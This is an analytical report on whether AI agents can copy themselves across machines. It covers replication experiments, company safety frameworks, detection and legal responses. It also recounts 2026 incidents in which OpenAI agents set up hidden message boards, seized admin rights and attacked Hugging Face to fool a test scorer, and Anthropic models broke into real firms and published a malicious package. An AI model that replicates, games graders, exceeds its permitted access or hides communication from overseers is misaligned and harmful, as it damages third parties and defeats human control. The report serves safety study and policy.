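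Lawyers doubt whether the bureau has the power to regulate computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it wider authority. A domestic rule requiring hosts to identify anyone renting a machine able to run a large model would be more relevant to spreading agents. But it would need a clear legal basis and would affect many researchers and small companies.

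### Replication in the companies' own rules

In published safety frameworks, leading AI companies name dangerous abilities and say what they will do if a model acquires them. Each of the three largest American developers gave replication a prominent place in its framework and later moved it.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold but had others for automated AI research and for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

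OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, assigned its highest risk level to a model that could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", which are risks that the company studies but for which the framework sets no threshold requiring particular safeguards.

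Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used tests of autonomous replication to help decide whether a model needed stricter protection. The October 2024 version replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing rather than automatically require new safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, focuses on sabotage and automated research.

These changes are defensible. Replication matters less if the copies are harmless, and a model that can automate AI research could probably also set up a server. But a fairly weak model might be good at spreading and poor at research, in which case it would not reach the newer thresholds.

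SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company that removes a replication threshold therefore also removes the legal duty that went with it. To prevent this, a legislature could require every framework to cover replication and let companies choose the tests and safeguards.

### What a host can see

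A company that rents out a virtual server can see how hard the processor is working, how much data goes in and out, the IP addresses people log in from, and how the customer pays. Hosts already use such signs to find hijacked accounts that are mining cryptocurrency, because mining keeps a processor busy day and night.

A copy with its own model would also put a heavy load on expensive processors, but so does every customer who rents them to run a model. A copy that contains only a scaffold is even harder to notice, because its traffic is mostly text going to and from an AI company, like that of thousands of ordinary apps. The host would have to look inside the machine to learn more, but contracts and privacy laws often restrict that, and the customer may have encrypted the data.

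The AI company that answers the copy's requests can read them, so it might spot an instruction to copy files to a new host, but it doesn't know whether the owner of that host has agreed. The bank knows whether the customer has reported the card stolen, but all it knows about the purchase is the name of the hosting company. Each has part of the evidence, and no general duty requires them to combine it.

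Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because so few accounts would contain a spreading agent. Suppose a host has a million accounts, 20 of which do. Its detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the result is typical of searches for rare events:

- correctly flagged: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- wrongly flagged: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Fewer than one in 250 of the flagged accounts would contain an agent, so the host could not simply shut them all down. It could first ask each customer to confirm the account, or pause only the account's ability to contact new machines. A warning from the AI company that listed specific keys or addresses would leave far fewer accounts to check, which is another reason to send incident reports to hosts.

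When an agent breaks into a machine instead of renting one, detection depends on the machine's owner, who may well miss the intrusion. Most of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice.

### Tracing an agent across borders

Suppose a hospital in Spain finds an agent on its server that came from a rented machine in Singapore. The host in Singapore can identify the account, but a Spanish investigator normally needs help from Singapore's authorities to obtain the records. If the records show that somebody opened the account from a hijacked computer in Brazil, the investigator has to start again with the Brazilian authorities. An agent that moves every few days can lengthen this chain faster than officials can follow it.

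Formal requests for evidence are slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention must run a 24-hour contact point and can ask each other to preserve data quickly. Preservation stops a host from deleting the evidence, but it doesn't oblige the host to hand it over at once or to turn off the machine.

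A host can shut down a machine without knowing who is behind it, whereas a government needs to know who is responsible before choosing how to respond to another state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent was responsible. In the scenario, they learned after about a week that uncontrolled agents were spreading through the world's networks. A week looks optimistic compared with the ten-month average for formal requests, although intelligence agencies don't rely on those.

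Many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread so widely. Their opinions about an invented scenario are weak evidence of how a real clean-up would go, and past removals of ordinary malware are better evidence.

### What two botnets suggest

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers controlled by whoever infected them. In August 2023, the FBI and police in several other countries took over Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The computers received their instructions through a small number of servers. The FBI redirected the computers to its own servers and used these to make each computer download a program that removed Qakbot, without the owner having to do anything.

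The police announced no arrests at the time, and by December Microsoft had seen a new campaign spreading Qakbot. But the removal still freed hundreds of thousands of machines in a few days. An agent whose copies all call one hosted model has a similar weakness, and switching to another provider would help it less if providers shared what they knew about it.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, was much harder to remove. It infected millions of computers and made each one check a list of web addresses, which changed daily, for instructions. At first the list had 250 addresses a day, and a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked them before the worm's creators could use them. A later version generated 50,000 a day across more than a hundred national and other domains. The group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate and largely kept the creators from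 controlling the infected computers.

In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands found that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm, although its creators had long since abandoned it. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference. AI agents that copied their own weights to new machines would depend even less on a central server than Conficker did, so cutting off their orders would not stop them. But Conficker survived partly because an idle worm is easy to overlook. A large model would slow its host down or run up a bill, which would give somebody a reason to investigate. A forgotten access key, like an idle worm, is easier to miss.

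The Qakbot operation also depended on legal authority. Since 2016, a US procedural rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers across the country, but only in investigations of the CFAA's damage offences. If nobody intended an agent to enter the computers, there may be no such offence. A judge might well grant the warrant while investigators were still finding out whether there was one, but a law on emergency removal could allow removal based on what the agent is doing, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

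### If ordinary removal fails

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), RAND also examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. One is the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions that Barnett mentions. At its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components, but a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold.

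The strongest part of each electromagnetic pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

The second measure is to shut down the internet by disrupting its routing or its address system, or by physically disconnecting equipment. The internet has too many alternative routes for this to work fully, and hospitals and banks depend on it. The third is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers these programs speculative and warns that they might get out of control too.

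Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore of the greatest importance. This supports the duties above, since each is meant to work before an AI has spread so far. It does not show that ordinary removal is hopeless, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines.

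### Open models on private hardware

Critics can object that these duties apply to the wrong people. When somebody downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, no AI company can refuse their requests, no host checks who they are, and they have no obligation to report anything. Ted Lieu argued for urgency in August by saying that advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, were already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). He was right about those incidents, but Anthropic's worm experiment used open models.

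It is unclear how the kill-switch bill would treat a company that sells access to a model and also publishes the weights, since the company couldn't stop the downloaded copies. The bill directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider how companies make weights available when it updates its definitions, so the department might exempt those copies, as the sponsor of California's SB 1047 did. Or it could read the duty strictly, which would make publishing the weights of a covered model a violation in itself.

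Supporters of the duties reply that a large model needs hardware that few people own. The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly:

M ≈ N × b / 8

Here *M* is in bytes, *N* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often reduce *b* from 16 to 4, which makes the model smaller but lowers its quality somewhat.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
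|---|---|---|
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | About 1,490 GB | About 370 GB |
| 27 billion (the model in Air and colleagues' experiments) | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

Even in its smaller form, GLM-5.2 would need at least five processors with 80 GB of memory each, and more to do useful work. Most machines like that are in data centres, whose owners can check customers and cut off the power. Governments may also learn more about where the chips are. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Inspectors could use that information to find the chips, though it wouldn't show which model each one runs.

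The reply is much weaker for the smaller model, which fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory when stored at 4 bits per parameter. Millions of people own suitable hardware, and no government is likely to register it all. Hardware requirements give less protection each time developers achieve the same skill with fewer parameters. A duty to test a model for replication before publishing it would still apply, but only to developers large enough for the law to cover. It would not apply to whoever modifies the model afterwards.

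A person who starts a spreading agent at home could therefore avoid every duty described here. The agent would still have to reach other machines, and few would have a suitable graphics card idle. If it rented servers, it would have to get past the hosts' checks. If it moved only its scaffold and called a hosted model, the company providing the model could cut it off. Duties on developers and hosts could therefore make later copies harder to keep running, even though they can't prevent the first from running.

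## Can AI agents copy themselves to other machines?

The case for any of these rules depends partly on whether an agent can get from one machine to another. In laboratory experiments, agents built on open models have copied their weights and scaffold to a second computer and started working copies there. In one experiment, the copies went on to a third and a fourth computer. But researchers had told these agents to spread and had prepared suitable machines for them. No agent in these experiments was shown paying for its own hardware or continuing to run while somebody tried to remove it.

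Success rates in these experiments range from zero to 90%. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work the researchers had already done, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent started with.

### The Fudan experiments

The first widely reported results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two open models and told each to replicate itself as a running instance "on the local device". A trial succeeded if it ended with a copy running separately from the original, with its own model server and agent program. Neither agent refused in any trial. The one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten.

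In an initial test, an agent copied itself between two computers on a local network. For safety, the team then ran all the counted trials on a single isolated machine. The 50% and 90% figures therefore measure self-replication on the local device, without propagation to other machines.

In three failed trials, the Llama agent had no workable plan, for example because it didn't realise that a copy needs a running model. Sometimes it started a dummy server and pretended that this was the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that its own model server was interfering with the copy, so it shut the server down, which switched the agent itself off.

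The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models with about 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each had ten trials, with a time limit of 40 minutes for the smaller models and two hours for the larger ones. This time the copy had to run in a different container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer, although both containers were on the same physical server.

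The prompt gave the agent the address and login for a service that would open the second container, which came with a suitable graphics processor. All the agent's files were in one folder, including scripts for starting its model. The team had deliberately left some necessary software off the folder's list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it. After each trial, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

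Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as nine. The agents based on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest reported success rate, at seven trials out of ten each. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a decent home computer, succeeded in three out of ten according to the results section, but the introduction gives a rate of 10% for a model of that size.

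With only ten trials, an agent that succeeds in seven could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. An agent that fails all ten might still succeed up to about a quarter of the time. The count of 11 is therefore best read as the minimum number of models that could do it in this set-up.

These results contradicted what AI companies had reported. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, generally stronger models on parts of the process, and the models had done poorly. OpenAI's o1, for instance, left major parts of the tasks undone, and in several attempts it used an easier model than the one OpenAI had asked it to install. The Fudan team attributed the difference to the companies' scaffolds, which it said hadn't brought out what the models could do. It added that nobody could check this because the companies hadn't published enough detail.

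That may be part of the explanation, but the tasks were also different. The companies asked agents to set up somebody else's software, while the Fudan agents had a folder that already contained a working agent and the scripts to start it. Copying a working installation is usually easier than making a new one. It is also how a real agent would try to copy itself, so the Fudan task is fair, but narrower than the paper's title suggests.

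The team also tested one agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, in harsher conditions, such as a target with missing software or too little disk space, and it still produced copies. In some runs it made room by deleting files already on the target. Doing this on a stranger's server would count as damage under the American computer-crime statute, whether or not the copy succeeded.

If copying into a prepared container is enough, a ban on systems "able to" copy themselves would cover models that companies published in 2024 and that nobody can now withdraw. If the ban covered only agents that can find and pay for their own machine, the Fudan trials would not show that any model falls under it.

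### RepliBench and its four parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, covers more of what an agent would have to do outside a laboratory, but doesn't ask any agent to do all of it in one go. The Institute worked backwards from a successful escape to the abilities it would require, and arrived at four:

- **obtaining weights**, which means getting the model's file out of a controlled environment;
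- **obtaining resources**, such as money or rented machines;
- **replicating onto compute**, or installing a working copy on a new system;
- **persistence**, which means keeping access to that system and staying out of human control for a long time.

The Institute then wrote 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider, including passing the email and text-message checks. In another, it has to fool a simple identity check with an invented document and a matching photograph. In a third, it has to install copies across a network, and the task tests whether those copies can do the same. Where possible, the Institute used simulated versions of banks, cloud companies and other outside services, so no agent opened a real account or spent real money.

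The best of the seven models that the Institute tested, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when the Institute used only the hardest versions. The score, called "pass@10", is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model can score 50% while succeeding in only about 7% of single attempts. The measure is sensible for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates what an agent could do if, for example, a bank would block it after its second false document.

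The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up an agent that would keep running reliably.

Some scores may understate what the models can do. A few models identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue. Others did nothing but reported the task as finished, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

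The Institute cautiously concludes that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate by itself in the wild, but that a model that can do each part separately might still fail to combine them. The first claim holds only if there is no way around the missing part. An agent can use its owner's account, as BobClaw did, or break into a machine instead of renting one. A failed identity check is therefore less reassuring about these agents than about agents that open their own accounts.

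### From under 5% to over 60%

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later figures for 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%.

It would be a mistake to read this as a 60% chance of escape. The figure combines separate tasks, each of which starts with the earlier steps already done. An agent in the wild would have to get through all four stages. If the chances at the stages are p₁ to p₄, and each is the chance of success once the previous stage is complete, its overall chance is:

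P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If a model succeeds 60% of the time at every stage, P is about 13%. A 60% average can also include much weaker stages. The Institute found that the leading models did best at obtaining money and machines, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. In an invented example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the two easier stages and 30% at each of the two harder ones still averages 60%, but P falls to about 7%.

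This calculation can also understate the danger, because an agent may get more than one try. If it has a 7% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. It may not get ten attempts if the first failure alerts somebody, and RepliBench isn't designed to measure how likely that is.

In December 2025, the Institute thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", and noted that its tasks were simplified. It based this judgement on models released no later than October 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so it is better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

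*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compared RepliBench with the larger Fudan study. It rated autonomous replication "weakly plausible" on the Fudan evidence and "weakly implausible" on the RepliBench evidence, and judged the overall evidence speculative. The reviewers' main objection is that neither study shows an agent replicating for long, without help, through a realistic series of obstacles.

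That objection is sound, but the two studies conflict less than the ratings suggest, because the same model could succeed in the Fudan tests and fail the Institute's. The Fudan agents didn't have to do the tasks that the Institute's agents failed. They had a login, so they didn't need to pass an identity check, and nobody was guarding the weights.

### Breaking in and then copying

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published an experiment on self-copying in May 2026. Air and colleagues did not give their agent the login that the Fudan agents had. It had to break into the target, find the login details there, install the model and check that the new copy answered. The team ran over 1,000 trials using 22 wordings of the prompt.

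The experiment still made several things easy for the model. The prompt named the machine to attack. Each target ran a web application with a single, fairly simple weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection. Anyone who got into the application could also reach login details for the whole machine, which the team admits is rare in practice. Every target also had the disk space and processors that the model needed.

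The main result is an increase from 6% to 81% between two Anthropic models released nine months apart. The team's counts for each stage show where the increase came from.

| Runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent didn't refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights on the target | 8 | 32 | 35 |
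| Model server started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but then failed to move the files or get the model running. Almost all of the improvement is therefore in installation, which is ordinary systems administration, and these figures don't show that newer models are better at breaking into well-defended machines. But installing a model on a stranger's server is much the same job as installing it on a test machine, so the installation results probably carry over best to the real world.

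Opus 4.6's 81% success rate excludes the four of its 40 runs in which it refused. If those count as failures, the rate is 72%. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting its refusals as failures lowers its rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, particularly an open model, because a user can train the refusals away. The refusals were also not very dependable. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its runs against the second target and in 78% of those against the third.

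The Qwen models provide better evidence of self-replication than Claude and GPT, which installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models moved their own weights and scaffold. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in nine of 47.

A copy matters more if it can copy itself in turn. The team set copies that Qwen3.5-122B had installed to attack new targets with different weaknesses. They succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. Given the 19% success rate at the first machine, only about one chain in 900 would get through all three if each copy had a single try.

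The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. A person entered one prompt at the beginning, and the agent and its copies did the rest in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each machine's settings pointed to the next target, so the copies didn't have to search for one. Air and colleagues report this as a single completed chain and give no success rate, so the result doesn't show how often such attempts work.

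Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* asked outside experts about the experiment. They were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about a runaway AI. The explicit instruction makes the experiment poor evidence about runaway agents, but the results are more relevant to criminal use because a criminal would also instruct the agent.

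### A worm that borrows processors

Most computers don't have processors that can run a capable model, so an agent using the Palisade design can't install itself on them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a design that partly avoids this limit. Their worm runs open models on some of the machines it takes over and uses those models to plan attacks on other machines, which may be ordinary office computers or small connected devices. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can refuse the worm's requests.

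According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers ran the worm on an isolated network that they had deliberately made vulnerable, and it spread to about 20 of 33 machines on average over fifteen runs of a week each.

Copies on small devices would depend on a model running elsewhere, much as BobClaw depends on an AI company. Disconnecting the machines that run the model would disable those copies, unless the worm could switch to other machines running the model. Defenders would at least know to check machines with powerful processors first.

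### What the companies report

AI companies' documents from 2026 are hard to compare with these experiments. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes the model finding and exploiting real weaknesses and escaping from a sandbox, but the episode didn't involve moving weights or making a copy.

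Anthropic's risk report on the same model lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of several routes to serious harm, alongside sabotage of safety research and an unauthorised copy running inside the company. The report assesses whether the model poses a significant risk overall, which depends on what the model tends to do and how well the company guards it, as well as on its skill. A model could therefore be rated low risk even if it were very good at installing copies.

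*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) and the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* test whether agents copy themselves under pressure, rather than whether they are able to.

### What the agents started with

| Experiment | Instruction | Way into the target | Hardware for the copy | What the agent copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Replicate yourself on this device | None needed | Already there | Its own weights and scaffold |
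| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* | Replicate yourself in a new container | Login in the prompt | Supplied with the container | Its own weights and scaffold |
| UK AI Security Institute | One part of the process at a time | Depends on the task | Test machines or a simulated provider | Weights chosen by the Institute |
| Air and colleagues | Break into a named machine and install the model | One simple weakness | Already on the target | Its own weights (Qwen), or Qwen's (Claude and GPT) |

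### From the laboratory to the internet

An agent on the open internet would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues didn't test this, but they think it is probably the main obstacle, because few publicly reachable servers have suitable processors, and even fewer of those are easy to break into.

The gap also limits how much the experiments can improve the earlier growth calculation, which used an invented rate of 0.2 new copies per copy per day. In the Palisade trials, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. An agent with an unlimited supply of prepared targets could attempt dozens of copies a day, but one that found a suitable server once a month would fall far below the invented rate. The removal rate is just as uncertain, because nobody in the trials tried to remove the copies.

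An agent could rent machines instead of searching for vulnerable ones, but it would need money. Air and colleagues estimate that a processor able to run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. That is a small sum for a criminal, or for an agent with access to a company card. None of these experiments shows an agent earning that much from real customers and spending it on its own upkeep, so they don't resolve the doubts METR raised about this step in late 2025.

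A new account may also require proof of **identity**. Every model failed RepliBench's simple identity check in April 2025, but the Institute expected scores to improve substantially because image generators had already got better since it ran the test. A real bank may also ask for a live video or compare the document with official records, so a test with one false photograph is weak evidence of whether a model could pass a bank's checks.

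The evidence on **surviving removal** is especially thin. In one Fudan trial, the researchers told an agent to prevent anyone from killing its process. The agent set up a standard background program that restarts other programs when they stop. When the researchers killed the process, a new one appeared. An administrator could defeat this by disconnecting the machine or wiping its disk. To survive that, an agent would need copies elsewhere, which this trial didn't test.

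Defenders could look for the transfer itself, since the larger Qwen model's files came to about 119 GB. Air and colleagues reply that such traffic is routine wherever people work with AI models, and that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The machines that can run a copy are mostly in such places, which strengthens their reply. A transfer of that size would stand out on a hospital's office network, but few of the computers there could run the model.

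The last gap concerns the **largest models**. At full precision, GLM-5.2 is over 12 times the size of the 119 GB model that Air and colleagues' agents copied. At the same speed, a step that took 30 to 60 minutes in their trials would take about 6 to 13 hours, or less if much of the time in the trials went on installation rather than copying. The agent could wait that long, but it would also need one of the few machines that can hold such a model, and would have to split the model correctly across the processors.

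Before it can copy itself, an agent running on a leading closed model must steal the model's weights from the company that guards them. The models tested in RepliBench struggled to do this even in simulation, and none of these experiments tried it against a real company's defences. The agents that have demonstrably copied themselves all ran on models that anybody can download, so they didn't need to steal the weights.

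## Do agents spread when nobody designed them to?

The agents in those experiments copied themselves because researchers had told them to. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems although neither company had meant them to, and some left accounts or running programs there. Neither company's report describes an agent installing a working copy of itself. As far as these reports show, the agents kept running where their operators had started them, even when they acted on other machines.

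Most of this happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack, so the agents had been told to break into something, but not into the systems they ended up in.

### Early signs at OpenAI

The first signs came from more ordinary tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few services it could reach.

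Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't have to break in.

On 26 May, agents on an unrelated research task found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The agents used tokens to create a repository there and run a small relay program that let them reach other websites. Working through that relay, they then used a second person's account to set up another. The relays contained no model, so they were not copies of the agents. But each was a program that nobody had asked for, running on another company's servers under a stranger's account.

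In late June, agents taking a hacking test gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory and created lasting user accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

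### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended weakness. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could all reach the rebuilt Artifactory, which had other flaws that its maker didn't know about.

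Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board came from those 198.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators relied on Sol to read most of the records, and warn that it made mistakes and that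 they probably didn't catch them all.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject flags calculated this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI and Fortune (2026) put more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

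On 10 July, an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data and then to run commands. OpenAI counts 41 dataset-processing machines on which its agents ran code. One agent installed a control script that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

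Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. But the agents had connected a hijacked machine at another cloud company to Hugging Face's private network and put stolen data in public repositories. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's timeline, mentions a small program that reactivated itself in every new sandbox. If that is accurate, the program was the most worm-like thing the agents left behind, but it would count as a copy of an agent only if the code it reloaded was one.

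Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the others on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert on 19 July about activity on its systems. Its staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, which it could do because the agents ran on its own hardware.

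The companies have since revised parts of their descriptions of the incident. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one edit replaced strong wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections to the test. OpenAI also added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. These corrections bear more on the attack's motive and extent than on how it is classified.

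### Many agents, but no copies

Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents on the board within three hours of the first message, and the total reached about 1,200 within five days. The number rose because agents that OpenAI had already started came across the board, and because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. A graph of this growth could easily be mistaken for evidence of replication.

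In the earlier growth calculation, each copy makes more copies, so the number can keep rising after the operator stops supplying agents. This group could grow only while the operator kept supplying them. It could still do a great deal of damage, which is a reason not to treat the number of agents as evidence of copying.

A handover between two of the agents came closer to replication. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that founded it received a message from a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent the new agent a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent took over the research and later coordinated hundreds of agents.

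The newcomer came close to passing the earlier test for replication, since it could carry on the founder's job without the founder. But OpenAI had started the newcomer, and the founder had copied only its notes, which seems to have been the easy part. If the founder had been able to launch a new run and had sent the notes there, it would have replicated in much the way BobClaw did.

The newcomer gave work to agents that were already running, so its coordination wasn't spawning either.

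Some agents also left scripts behind to report what the scorer did after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators. This didn't require the earlier agents to still be running or the later ones to be copies of them.

Training may also have helped the behaviour survive, since deleting agents' messages doesn't undo what their model has learned. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, but agents built another two days later by a different method. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the first board was in use, and thinks that rewarding improvised communication during training probably made the idea more obvious to it.

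Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The worm installed itself on each new machine and ran there, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly controlled other machines remotely. Unlike OpenAI, Morris meant his program to enter strangers' computers, which matters for criminal liability. The two cases are more alike when it comes to damage, since Morris, like OpenAI, underestimated what his program would do.

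### Three break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models entered the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs, the earliest of which dated from April.

In a hacking exercise, each model had to find a flag on another machine, and Anthropic set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, had left them with internet access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they therefore didn't have to break out.

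Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the invented target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that didn't make it stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

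Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling an invented company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and Mythos used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks then removed the package.

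To publish the package, Mythos needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number for one email service, then tried to find money to pay for one, and failed at both. Eventually it found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number. OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. The agents used other people's credentials instead. Both cases support the earlier point that an agent's failure at one step is reassuring only if the agent has no way around it.

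Early in the run, Mythos reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' dates were in 2026.

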